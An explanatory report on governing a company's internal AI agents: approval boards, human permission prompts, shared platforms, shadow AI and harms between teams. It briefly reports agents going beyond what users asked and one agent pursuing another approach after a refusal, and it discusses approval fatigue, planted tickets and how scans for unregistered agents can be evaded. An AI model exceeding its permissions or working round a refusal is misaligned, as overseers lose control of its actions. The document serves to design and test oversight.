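The new guidance gives only limited support to a central approval board. The regulators write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank's risk department is structured. The guidance isn't binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank can't cite it as requiring outsiders to approve its support agent. The regulators still expect banks to govern such tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the regulators involved,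 announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The three conditions are useful anyway. A colleague on the support team has expertise in refunds but isn't independent, while a security reviewer is independent but has probably never heard of the month-end credit. A junior reviewer from outside the team may have both independence and expertise and still achieve nothing if the head of support can overrule every objection.

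DORA replies that recorded peer review can satisfy segregation of duties, because a colleague of the author still approves every change. Automated limits apply even when the colleague agrees, as in DORA's example of a check that blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold.

This prevents one person from having complete control, but it doesn't make the colleague independent. Two people on the same team can both be too optimistic about an agent they want to launch. That seems acceptable when their mistake would mostly hurt their own work, as with the wording of a refund email, but less so when the agent could expose customers' data. Even then, a security specialist from outside the team could check only the agent's permissions and its resistance to planted tickets, and leave the refunds to the support team, which would also shorten the queue.

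### What approval means for an agent

A change advisory board approves code that will mostly do the same thing next week, but much of what the support agent will do is still undetermined when it is approved.

The evidence on delay applies fairly well to agents, since a queue forms the same way whatever the reviewers are reading. The evidence on failures applies less well, because DORA and the FCA counted failures that disrupted a service, which people tend to notice quickly. An overpayment like the shop's $90 doesn't disrupt a service, so an agent can look successful on these measures while making costly mistakes.

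Outside reviewers can still reliably judge some things before launch, such as which records the agent can read, where it can send email, and which actions need a person's consent. These limits don't vary from run to run if software enforces them. It is a much less promising use of reviewers' time to guess from a few transcripts how the agent will treat an unusual customer.

Reviewers also have to check an agent again after launch. The bank guidance pairs validation with continued monitoring of a model's results. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before anyone has validated it, the regulators suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely. A company could similarly give a new support agent a low refund limit until the review is complete.

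A person can also approve single actions as the agent proposes them, as the clerk does when the email rule returns "ask". The clerk sees the actual email, which no reviewer could have seen before launch. How well this works depends on whether the clerk reads it.

### How closely people look

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. As with the boards, the approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. But Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous requests, which the FCA's figures couldn't show. It gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers,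 or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain some of the decline. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so an engineer guarding a real customer database would probably do better than 13.6%, though it is hard to say by how much.

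Anthropic published these results in support of an automated reviewer that it was making the default. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and didn't get worse in long sessions. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People did much better in a browser game that asked them to approve or deny an AI agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions and found that the average player missed about a third of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session of harmless ones and didn't know the study was about such commands. The support clerk's job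 is more like the testers'. Some players also did well by blocking nearly everything. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

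The group with standing rules saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked less unwanted activity than either of the other groups. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. At four rules each, the group had 35 members, who faced 245 unwanted actions. About 60% of these (148) went through, and a person had approved 133 of them. Based on the differences Yan reports, roughly 40% went through when people were asked about every action, and 46% with the automated reviewer. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why the standing rules did worse. But the result is a warning to anyone writing a central library, because "ask" is the easy choice when people can't agree on "allow" or "deny".

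Many requests also give people too little to go on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of agents harming users' files,

 found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. One example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is a request to run a short setup script. It looks routine, but whoever approves it permits everything inside the script.

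*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, so even a full description of the action is sometimes not enough. When the clerk sees an email to j.doe, they need to know whether j.doe is the customer whose records the agent opened four steps earlier. The gateway should show that along with the email.

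Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If a clerk refuses to let the support agent email an account history, the company needs a rule that also stops the agent from putting the same history in a reply to the ticket.

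In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also worry that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. At the support desk, for example, a clerk who has spent two years approving an agent's refunds may no longer remember how to work one out.

In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones. Users often reject a plan because they want something different, though, so the figures don't show that people catch 39% of dangerous plans.

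Nearly all of these people were supervising an agent that worked for them. Outsiders wouldn't share their impatience to finish the task, but they would know less about it and could face far more requests. If each of the 400 agents asked for approval twice a day, a central reviewer would get 800 requests. Spending 30 seconds on each would take almost seven hours a day, and by Anthropic's measure, attention had already fallen sharply after 50 requests.

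A company can check its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method. It could occasionally show the clerk a fake request to email a customer's history to a stranger, with sending switched off, and record whether the clerk stops it. To test approval before launch, it could prepare a dozen agents with known faults, such as the forgotten tool for exporting the customer list or a refund rule that ignores the month-end credit. If colleagues and outsiders reviewed the same dozen separately, the company would get a first idea of which faults each group misses.

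## Do teams work better when a shared platform carries the controls?

An outside reviewer will ask how the support agent logs in, whether it records its actions, and who can switch it off, and will then ask the same about the other 399 agents. If the platform team's standard tools already handle these things, a team that builds with them has answered the questions in advance. Companies got this idea from ordinary software development, where a platform team's work is called platform engineering.

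### Paved roads and golden paths

In 2012, operations specialists handled releases and repairs for Netflix's Edge Engineering group, which was responsible for the first layer of services that streaming depends on. They knew less about each change than the developers who wrote it, so they took longer to find faults, and releases took weeks. In 2018, Netflix described how it had moved to teams that run what they build, as Amazon had done.

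Every development team then had to release, monitor and repair its own services. Much of this work was the same across teams, so Netflix had central teams build common tools for it. Netflix uses the term "paved road" for the tools and practices that these central teams formally support. Nobody has to use it, but the central teams try to make it far more pleasant than the alternatives. A team whose needs are too specialised for the central teams can build its own solution. Netflix accepted that several groups would sometimes build the same thing in parallel and have to merge their versions later.

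Spotify's teams had also been free to work in their own ways. Spotify's *A Product Story* describes 15 versions of the same service, each for a slightly different need, and new teams that built another instead of sorting through them. Engineers learned by asking colleagues how to do things, which the company nicknamed "rumour-driven development". Around 2014, eight engineers used an internal hack week to write a tutorial, called the Golden Path, on the recommended way to build a backend service. According to Spotify's *How We Use Golden Paths to Solve Fragmentation in Our Software Ecosystem*, engineers could leave the path but wouldn't get the same support.

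Netflix's security team worked similarly. Its head, Jason Chan, called this "guardrails instead of gates" in Heavybit's *Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*. A gate is a point where a project stops until its developers have talked to security. Hasnain's *The Show Must Go On* quotes Netflix as saying that, without a gate, a team with a typical paved-road application could go from an empty project to a working site with a secure login in just under ten minutes. This saved days or even weeks per application, partly because security had less left to review.

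Developers didn't necessarily care that the tools had started as a security project. Part of the attraction, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, was that Netflix's standard login library was easy to debug and showed them who was using their application.

A control built into the agents' default tool doesn't need separate approval for each new agent, because somebody has already approved the tool. If the standard email tool holds every message to an unfamiliar address, a reviewer doesn't have to examine how each one handles such addresses. The reviewer only needs to know that the agent has no other way to send email, which software can check by looking up the agent's permissions in the registry. If the agent can write and run its own code, the company also has to block other routes out of its network.

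This could greatly shorten the queue for outside review. In the earlier example, a central group that could complete 50 reviews a week received 48 requests and took half a week on average to decide each one. If half of those requests were for agents that used only approved tools and needed no review, 24 would remain. The average would fall to 1/(50 − 24) week, or about an hour and a half of working time.

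### Google's readiness reviews

Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes how the company turned review questions into code. The company's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services running, did a "production readiness review" before they took over a service. Originally, the service had usually launched by then, so teams needed the review to get the SREs' help, not to launch.

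Google's reviewers worked through a checklist, which included whether an update affected an unreasonably large part of the system at once and whether the service reported its errors to the central logs. They then helped the developers fix any problems. Each service typically took two or three engineers two or three quarters, and Google never had enough engineers. Different teams also kept rebuilding the same features, such as logging, and the reviewers had no easy way to copy a fix from one service to the next.

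Google then built frameworks, sets of ready-made code for jobs such as logging, monitoring and handling overload. A service built on a framework has standard logging from the start, so reviewers have less to check. Taking over such a service usually needed one engineer for one quarter. If the engineers did nothing else, each service took 1 engineer-quarter instead of 4 to 9, and a group of 20 could take on 20 services a quarter instead of two to five.

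Google doesn't compare outages before and after adopting the frameworks, and the services built on them may have been newer and simpler. The account is also about a decade old, and the book it comes from, Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, now has a completely rewritten edition. Still, the frameworks also helped services that would never have been reviewed. A security reviewer may never look at an agent that finds free meeting rooms, but that agent can have the same log and off switch as the support agent.

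Shared code also let Google divide responsibility more clearly. SREs could support the common infrastructure while developers answered calls about bugs in their own applications. At the company with 400 agents, the platform team would respond at night if the gateway failed, and the support team would respond if its agent issued refunds in error. The frameworks reduced the work of inspection, but Google kept using all its forms of review.

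### DORA's mixed results in 2024

Netflix, Spotify and Google were describing their own systems. DORA's 2024 survey covered many more companies and found less favourable results. Users of an internal developer platform had 8% higher individual productivity and 10% higher team performance than people without one, and their organisations performed 6% better. But throughput was 8% lower. This measure combines how quickly and how often a team releases changes with how long it takes to recover from a failed release. Change stability, which is higher when fewer releases fail or need unplanned repairs, was 14% lower.

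These percentages refer to self-reported scores. DORA rates individual productivity from 0 to 10, so for someone at 7, a gain of 8% is about half a point. DORA also defined platforms so broadly that 89% of respondents used one, which leaves a small comparison group whose companies may be unusual in other ways.

DORA suggests that throughput is lower because a platform sends each change through more systems, for testing, security checks, deployment and monitoring, and every handoff can add time. Throughput was 6% lower for respondents who had to use the platform for every task in an application's life. A platform that doesn't suit a task will slow down people who aren't allowed to use anything else, though DORA doesn't regard the connection as definitive. Individual and team productivity were both 5% higher when users could complete their tasks without relying on a team that supports the platform.

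DORA offers three possible explanations for the lower stability:

- Teams take more risks because they can quickly undo a bad change.
- The platform runs whatever tests a team has written, but the team doesn't improve them.
- Companies with failing releases and exhausted staff build platforms in the hope of fixing both.

The extra failures might be acceptable if teams are experimenting more, and the platform didn't cause them if they began before it was adopted. Faster recovery would support the idea that teams take more risks because they can undo bad changes, but DORA includes recovery time in throughput, which fell. Recovery could still have improved if releases slowed enough to outweigh the improvement.

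A company with agents should worry most about the weak-tests explanation, because a platform that reruns the support agent's tests after every change will run them just as reliably if they are poor.

### Platform quality and the effect of AI

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Because 90% of organisations already had a platform, it measured platform quality by how many of 12 characteristics, such as being easy to use, each respondent said their platform had. Better platforms were associated with higher productivity, better organisational performance, modestly higher throughput and slightly less stability.

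DORA's 2024 survey compared people with and without a platform, while its 2025 survey compared better platforms with worse ones. The apparent reversal in throughput may therefore not be a real one, because people with a good platform could work faster than people with a bad one and still work slower than people with none.

DORA found that adopting AI had a negligible effect on organisational performance where the platform was poor and a strong positive effect where it was good. But AI came with more friction for people on good platforms. DORA guesses that these platforms were preventing inappropriate uses of AI. That may be right, but blocking useful work would also cause friction.

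The same people rated their platform and their organisation's performance, so someone who likes their employer may have scored both highly. DORA noticed a similar effect within the platform ratings, where a developer's overall impression influenced the score for every feature. This bias could explain part of the link between good platforms and good results, but it less easily explains why AI helped only where platforms were good. A bigger limitation for internal agents is that DORA asked about AI in software development, while the support agent refunds customers and sends them email.

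DORA won't run a 2026 survey to update these figures, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). It has instead published a framework for calculating the return on AI-assisted development. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a podcast summary, repeats the warning that companies without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews get more chaos from AI. It also mentions a dip in productivity over the first one to three months.

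*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) uses records of more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August, which avoids the problem of self-reporting. Success rates on teams' main versions of their code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams still weren't delivering faster. The published findings don't compare companies with and without good platforms, so they can't replace DORA's survey.

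AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify had long-established golden paths, but it still had to change its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back bad releases in response. A platform team that builds controls for 400 agents should expect to rebuild some of those controls when the agents become busier.

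### What to make compulsory for agents

Netflix and Spotify let teams leave the supported path, and DORA's 6% figure for exclusive platform use suggests that they were right to. But that figure applies to teams that must use the platform for everything. Sending every agent's calls through one gateway, as Uber does, is a much smaller requirement, so the figure is weak evidence of how much it would burden teams.

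Voluntary use is also a weak basis for security. Netflix concedes that it is nearly impossible to get every team to use every feature for its most important needs. If 90% of the 400 agents used the standard email tool by choice, 40 would not, and an attacker needs only one of them. Those 40 could well include the most powerful agents, since standard tools suit unusual agents least.

A company can therefore make the controls that protect other people compulsory and let teams choose the rest:

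| Part of the agent | Who supplies it | Must the team use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Login, log and off switch | Platform team | Yes, because investigators need them for every agent |
| Check on where customer data goes | Platform team, at the gateway | Yes, because a leak harms people outside the team |
| Software for running tests | Platform team | No, if the team can show equivalent results |
| Test cases and refund rules | Support team | The team writes its own, because it knows the customers |
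| Software for building the agent | Platform team recommends one | No, because better software may appear within months |

DORA warns companies not to standardise AI tools and methods too much while these are changing so quickly. That is a good reason to put controls at the gateway, where a check on email works the same way whatever software a team used to build its agent.

The default tools can also remove permissions that an agent doesn't need. McPeak, a security engineer at Netflix, argued that a central gatekeeper for permissions doesn't scale well and would probably slow teams down. Netflix instead collected data on what each application did and adjusted its permissions automatically. The same method would remove the support agent's forgotten tool for exporting the customer list after, say, 90 days without use. It would also remove a tool that the agent needs only once a year, so the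 team should get a warning first. Adding permissions automatically would be riskier, since a planted ticket could make an agent request the access that an attacker wants.

Some teams will have good reasons to leave the supported path. In a Netflix security talk that InfoQ published, the speaker says that "power users" who need very broad permissions get separate cloud accounts, which limit the damage if something goes wrong. A team that wants to try unsupported agent software could likewise get an account with invented customers and no connection to the real email system. It could start experimenting the same day and would need the compulsory controls only when it wanted real data.

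Tools that hide too much also cause problems. Clark (2025) recalls in *Scale or Fail as Spotify's Growth Exposed the Abstraction Paradox* that Spotify's simplified tools hindered its response to incidents. If the gateway blocks the support agent's email and returns only "error", the support team can't tell whether the cause is an attack, a new rule or a broken server. The message should name the rule and the person who can change it. In DORA's 2025 survey, clear feedback on tasks was the feature most closely tied to a good overall experience, yet it was among the lowest rated.

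### How to tell whether the platform serves its users

Adoption is a useful measure only where teams have a choice, because every team will use a compulsory gateway, however bad it is. The platform team could instead measure how long a new agent takes to reach its first real ticket, and how many steps on the way require help from outside the agent's own team. A platform becomes another approval queue if its team falls into what DORA calls the "ticket-ops trap", spending all its time on individual requests and never building self-service tools.

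Spotify found that its tutorials were a simple test of its platform. Engineers often complained that the tutorials were too long, but they listed every step engineers had to take, so Spotify had to shorten the process itself. New engineers work through a tutorial in their first two weeks, so the platform team regularly gets feedback from people who aren't yet used to the platform's faults. The company with 400 agents could ask each new developer to build a small agent and note where they get stuck.

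The company could also run an experiment, which would give better evidence than any of DORA's surveys. If the platform team gave its new tools to 20 randomly chosen teams and made the other 20 wait six months, the two groups would differ only by chance at the start. Six months should be long enough to get past an early dip in productivity. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare, but there would be enough data on failed releases, launch times and refunds that a clerk had to reverse. The company should take these figures from its logs rather than asking the teams, because in DORA's 2024 survey, platform users felt more productive even though more of their releases failed.

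## Do teams go round central control?

Suppose the support agent is waiting for central approval while tickets pile up. A developer on the team could run a copy on a laptop, outside the gateway and under their own login, and have it answering customers by the afternoon. The copy would have no registry entry, and the ticket system would record its work as the developer's. This would be shadow IT, technology that employees use or build for work without the approval of the group responsible for it.

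### Why employees avoid approved systems

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 scientific publications from 2000 to 2018 and counted how many mentioned each cause:

| Cause | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| Official systems lack something that users need | 41% |
| The IT department and the business units understand each other badly | 41% |
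| Employees expect to work better, or copy their colleagues | 30% |
| The IT department responds slowly | 21% |
| The unapproved option looks cheaper | 19% |
| The company has no rule, or a weak one | 12% |
| Employees don't know the rule or what could go wrong | 8% |

These are shares of publications, not of employees, so a cause that researchers seldom study will look rare. Ignorance of the rule may be more common than it looks. Few publications discuss it, but in one that does, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were breaking them.

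Poor fit is hardest to avoid in unusual work. Raković, Sakal and colleagues write in *Shadow IT* that people mostly turn to shadow IT for non-routine problems that the official system has no function for. Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) secretly used generative AI even though their companies banned it. One explained that they couldn't keep switching windows to find a chat message while a whole meeting waited.

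A better official system might not stop everyone from using shadow systems, though. In another study that Klotz and colleagues cite, people who used shadow systems found the mandatory system just as useful as people who didn't use them did.

Estimates of how common shadow IT was before the AI boom vary widely. Klotz and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of employees use unapproved software. A later review of 67 studies, *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, puts adoption at 30 to 40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022. Part of the gap must come from differences in what is counted, since far more people install an unapproved app than build a system.

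The consequences were mixed. A third of the publications in the 2019 review mention higher productivity, and a third mention risks to security or privacy. At one company, employees built a web platform for construction drawings and order scheduling that supported its sales staff and engineers. But shadow systems often held data that disagreed with the official records, and many depended on one or two people who might leave. In one study, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

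### Unapproved AI in 2025 and 2026

The largest survey on AI at work comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Of the employees, 58% regularly used AI for work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) also cites the survey's findings that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

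Many of the newer surveys come from companies with something to sell. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49% of 2,000 employees surveyed in Britain and the United States by BlackFog, a security vendor, said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 used AI tools they had found themselves. But 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, and many of these employees may therefore have had no approved tool to use.

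Most of this is people typing into chatbots, a weaker form of what the developer with the laptop is doing. Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* gives a closer figure from BlackFog's survey, in which about 51% connected AI tools to other systems without the IT department's approval.

The best-known figure on agents themselves comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, and 41% had done so more than once, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% also doesn't show how many unknown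 agents each company had, because a company that found one forgotten agent among 400 counts the same as a company that found 200. An unknown agent doesn't prove that anyone avoided a rule either, since four in ten respondents had found such agents in purchased software with built-in automation.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make shadow IT grow faster than before, because an unapproved agent can write scripts and set up automations that nobody approved either, and some of those can create more. In their model, the stock of unapproved tools grows without limit if

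σφ > δ

Here φ is the share of tools that are agentic, σ is the number of new tools each agentic tool creates a month, and δ is the share of all tools the company retires each month. In Canale and Soulis's illustration, σφ is 0.10. If the company retires 5% of its tools a month, the number of tools eventually grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. If it retires 15%, the number levels off at ten tools per employee, still ten times the level without agents. They know of no measurement of σ, so nobody can say whether any real company is above the threshold.

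### How IBM priced shadow AI

Companies that sell AI security often quote a figure of $670,000, the extra cost of a data breach at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. It comes from IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations. The institute interviews people at organisations that have had a breach, estimates what it cost, including detection and lost business, and compares average costs between groups.

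Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also be larger or have weaker security, so a difference between averages doesn't establish that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Because every organisation in the study had already had a breach, the figure also doesn't measure how likely shadow AI is to lead to one. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* quotes a smaller figure from the same report, an average of $200,000 added by security incidents involving shadow AI. IBM sells security and governance software, and the larger figure spread more widely.

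The share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43% in the 2026 edition, which was based on 602 breached organisations (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Some of that rise may reflect wider use of AI at work or better detection.

### When waiting costs more than getting caught

A sensible team might go round the council when waiting for approval costs more than the expected penalty for launching without it. Suppose each day without its agent costs the support team $2,000 in overtime, and approval takes 15 days. Waiting then costs $30,000. If the team launches without approval, there is a 10% chance that security finds out and the team loses $100,000 from its budget. That is an expected penalty of $10,000, so going round the council is $20,000 cheaper. If approval took 3 days, waiting would cost only $6,000, and the team would do better to wait.

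The break-even point is $10,000 ÷ $2,000 = 5 days. If approval still took 15 days, the company would have to raise the chance of detection above 30%, or the penalty above $300,000, to make waiting cheaper.

The numbers are invented, and people don't decide only by expected cost. Many follow rules out of habit or conscience, and someone who has never heard of a rule doesn't weigh the penalty for breaking it. The penalty may also be less likely than the security team thinks. In an August 2025 Cybernews survey of 1,003 employed Americans, described by MarketingProfs, 59% used unapproved AI and 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used such tools themselves, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Managers who use unapproved tools themselves would find it awkward to punish the support team.

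### Faster approval and an easier approved route

Under the model, faster approval is the preferred remedy because it changes the team's choice without more policing. A shared queue and exemptions for agents built only from approved tools would shorten the wait. AWS also warns that teams will build around a slow approval process, but offers no data. The evidence is indirect. Studies of shadow IT often cite slowness as a cause, though only about half as often as poor fit.

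Use of personal AI accounts at work has fallen as approved, company-managed accounts have spread. Netskope, which sells network security and can observe its customers' traffic, reports that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). About 9% of users had both at the end of that period, so about 38% used only personal accounts. By July 2026 that share was 30%, according to IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double*.

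The number of people using personal accounts probably rose by around 80% over the same first year, even as their share of users fell to 47%, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. For every 100 users at the start, 78 had personal accounts. A year later, about 141 out of 300 did. The rise might have been much larger without the company accounts, but Netskope has no comparison group to test this.

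### Finding the agents that nobody registered

A company can search several kinds of records for unregistered agents, and each has a different gap:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections to AI providers | Laptops outside the company's network, and models that run on the laptop itself |
| Logins and permissions | Apps that employees have let into company mail or files | An agent working under an employee's own login |
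| Card payments and expense claims | Paid AI subscriptions | Free tools |
| Software on laptops | Installed agents and their settings | Agents that run only briefly or inside a virtual machine |

Spending records miss a lot, because 58% of the people using unapproved AI in BlackFog's survey relied on free versions. Identity records can also mislead. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a company Akamai recently bought that monitors AI use in browsers. In that data, 47% of workplace AI conversations ran under personal identities. Of the conversations under company email addresses, 14.4% used personal subscriptions, and someone checking only the address would have counted those as approved.

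Finding agents on laptops is harder than searching for a list of product names, because a working agent can be a few dozen lines of code. Agents also behave much like ordinary software, such as package installers, which connect to remote services and run commands too. Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows that checks both a program's behaviour and whether it connects to a known AI provider. They tested it on one computer with 12 simulated agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless programs, running each five times. Two simpler rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every harmless program built to act like an agent. The new detector flagged none of these and detected each agent in most of that agent's runs.

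The detector caught an agent that works only occasionally in about a third of its scans. It scans every hour, so if the scans were independent, the chance of missing such an agent for an eight-hour day would be (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. But an agent on a regular schedule could run between scans every time. A developer who controls their own laptop can also hide an agent deliberately.

The detector shows the user the company's policy and asks them to acknowledge it, but doesn't stop the agent. This is a simple way to inform users who don't know the rule, but it does little about a 15-day wait.

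### Amnesty and blocking

Once the company finds the laptop agent, the other 39 teams may hide theirs better. To avoid this, the company could offer an amnesty, giving everyone 30 days to register their agents with an owner, a purpose and a list of permissions, and promising not to discipline anyone for having built one. It would remove dangerous permissions at once and leave other permissions in place until someone reviews them. After the deadline, unregistered agents would lose their access. The company shouldn't repeat the amnesty every year, or teams will wait for the next one.

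Klotz and colleagues give some support to the idea of an amnesty. They suggest that employees might ask the IT department for help if it supported what they had built, which would bring hidden systems into the open. This is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. A company that offers an amnesty must also decide what to do with everything people register. If people register 150 agents in a month and reviewers take half a year to assess them, few people will come forward again.

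Blocking is common and easier to measure. Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps, and calls the policy very effective. The number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number used by the average organisation grew from six to eight. But most employees would never have tried most of these apps, and Netskope's data doesn't include developers' use of AI on personal phones.

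*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) models the choice and finds that prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as doing almost nothing, while layered technical controls substantially reduce the risk of data leaks. The result depends on the values chosen for the model. David Kuo, an executive director at the bank Wells Fargo, also opposes blocking AI because people will find ways around it, according to *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI* in Communications of the ACM. For agents, it seems more promising to have the customer database reject any that bypass the gateway, since that works whichever AI app the developer's copy uses.

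### A slow centre or a careless team

UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards should be nervous about the rise of "shadow AI"* reports Professor Jackson's view that shadow AI is more a symptom of organisational failure than of employee misconduct. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company had approved nothing suitable, which suggests that most would agree with Jackson.

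But 60% of them would also accept security risks to work faster or meet a deadline, and much of that risk isn't theirs to accept. According to TechRound, the recruitment company SThree found that 81% of British tech workers said they understood the dangers of unapproved AI tools and 50% used them every week, so ignorance can't explain all of this use.

The invented numbers for the support team can fit either view. Suppose an unreviewed agent has a 5% chance of a leak that costs customers and other teams $1 million, so the expected harm is $50,000. If central review would halve the expected harm, it is worth $25,000 to everyone together. But the support team compares the cost of waiting only with its own expected penalty of $10,000.

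| Wait | Cost of waiting | What the team does | What would be best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $6,000 | Waits | Waiting |
| 10 days | $20,000 | Goes round the council | Waiting |
| 15 days | $30,000 | Goes round the council | Launching without this review |

A 15-day central review is too slow, because the delay does more harm than the review prevents. A team that bypasses a 10-day review, however, is ignoring a risk that others bear. In both cases the security team finds an unregistered agent on a laptop, so that finding alone doesn't show which problem led to it.

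So counting unregistered agents can't settle the argument, but reviewing a sample of them might. The company could pick 30 at random from those it finds and put them through the normal review. If 27 pass unchanged, the council has mostly been delaying harmless work. If ten can email customer records to anyone, faster approval alone won't be enough, because a quick and competent review would have refused them too.

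## Can any one team see the harms that arise between teams?

Two agents can do harm together even if each is registered and has passed a competent review. In the earlier example, the support agent asked the billing team's agent about a disputed charge, and its next email could then contain both teams' data. Neither team's log looks wrong, because the support team's shows only a question and an email, and the billing team's shows only an answer to another team's agent.

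Software companies faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when many split large programs into microservices, small programs that separate teams own and release independently.

### How Uber's services outgrew its engineers

Around 2012, Uber ran mainly on two large programs. One faulty change could take the whole company offline, and teams couldn't release their work separately. By 2020, Uber had replaced them with about 2,200 critical microservices, according to *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* (Gluck, 2020), a post on Uber's own blog. Gluck doubts that the company could have grown as it did without microservices.

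The trouble began as Uber grew from hundreds of engineers to thousands. To find the cause of one problem, engineers had to work through about 50 services owned by 12 teams. Even a simple feature often required changes to several teams' services. Teams ended up writing code in each other's services and sometimes releasing those services for the owners. Each service still had an owner, but the owners couldn't see the whole path of a request.

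Uber responded by sorting its services into 70 domains, each a group of services with a related purpose, such as fares or map search. It had implemented about half of them by July 2020. Each domain has one entry point for calls from outside, so other teams no longer need to know which services lie behind it. The maps organisation had 80 services behind three entry points. Uber also arranged the domains in five layers and let services depend only on the layers below their own. A fault in a lower layer can affect more of the company, so a service's layer gives a rough idea of how far a fault in it could spread.

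Teams could still add their own rules to another team's domain. For example, several teams need to check things such as safety and compliance before a driver goes online. Each team registers a check that returns yes or no, without having to read the other teams' code, and a single no keeps the driver offline.

Gluck reports that one early user of this method cut the time to add a feature from three days to three hours. But the article has no figures on outages, or on the number of services that engineers now search when something breaks. It is therefore better evidence that the method speeds up building than that it helps engineers spot faults between teams.

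### Why Segment went back to one program

Segment, now part of Twilio, forwards data about its customers' users to more than 100 outside products, such as Google Analytics. According to Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018), one slow product used to delay the data for all the others, so engineers gave each product a separate service. They also wrote shared code for jobs that every service had to do. When they were short of time, they updated the shared code in only one service, and eventually every service had a different version. By the time there were more than 140 services, three full-time engineers spent most of their time keeping the system running.

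Segment merged everything into one program with one version of each piece of shared code. A single engineer could then release a change in minutes. The team made 32 improvements to the shared code under the old arrangement and 46 a year later. But a bug in one product's code could now crash the service for every product.

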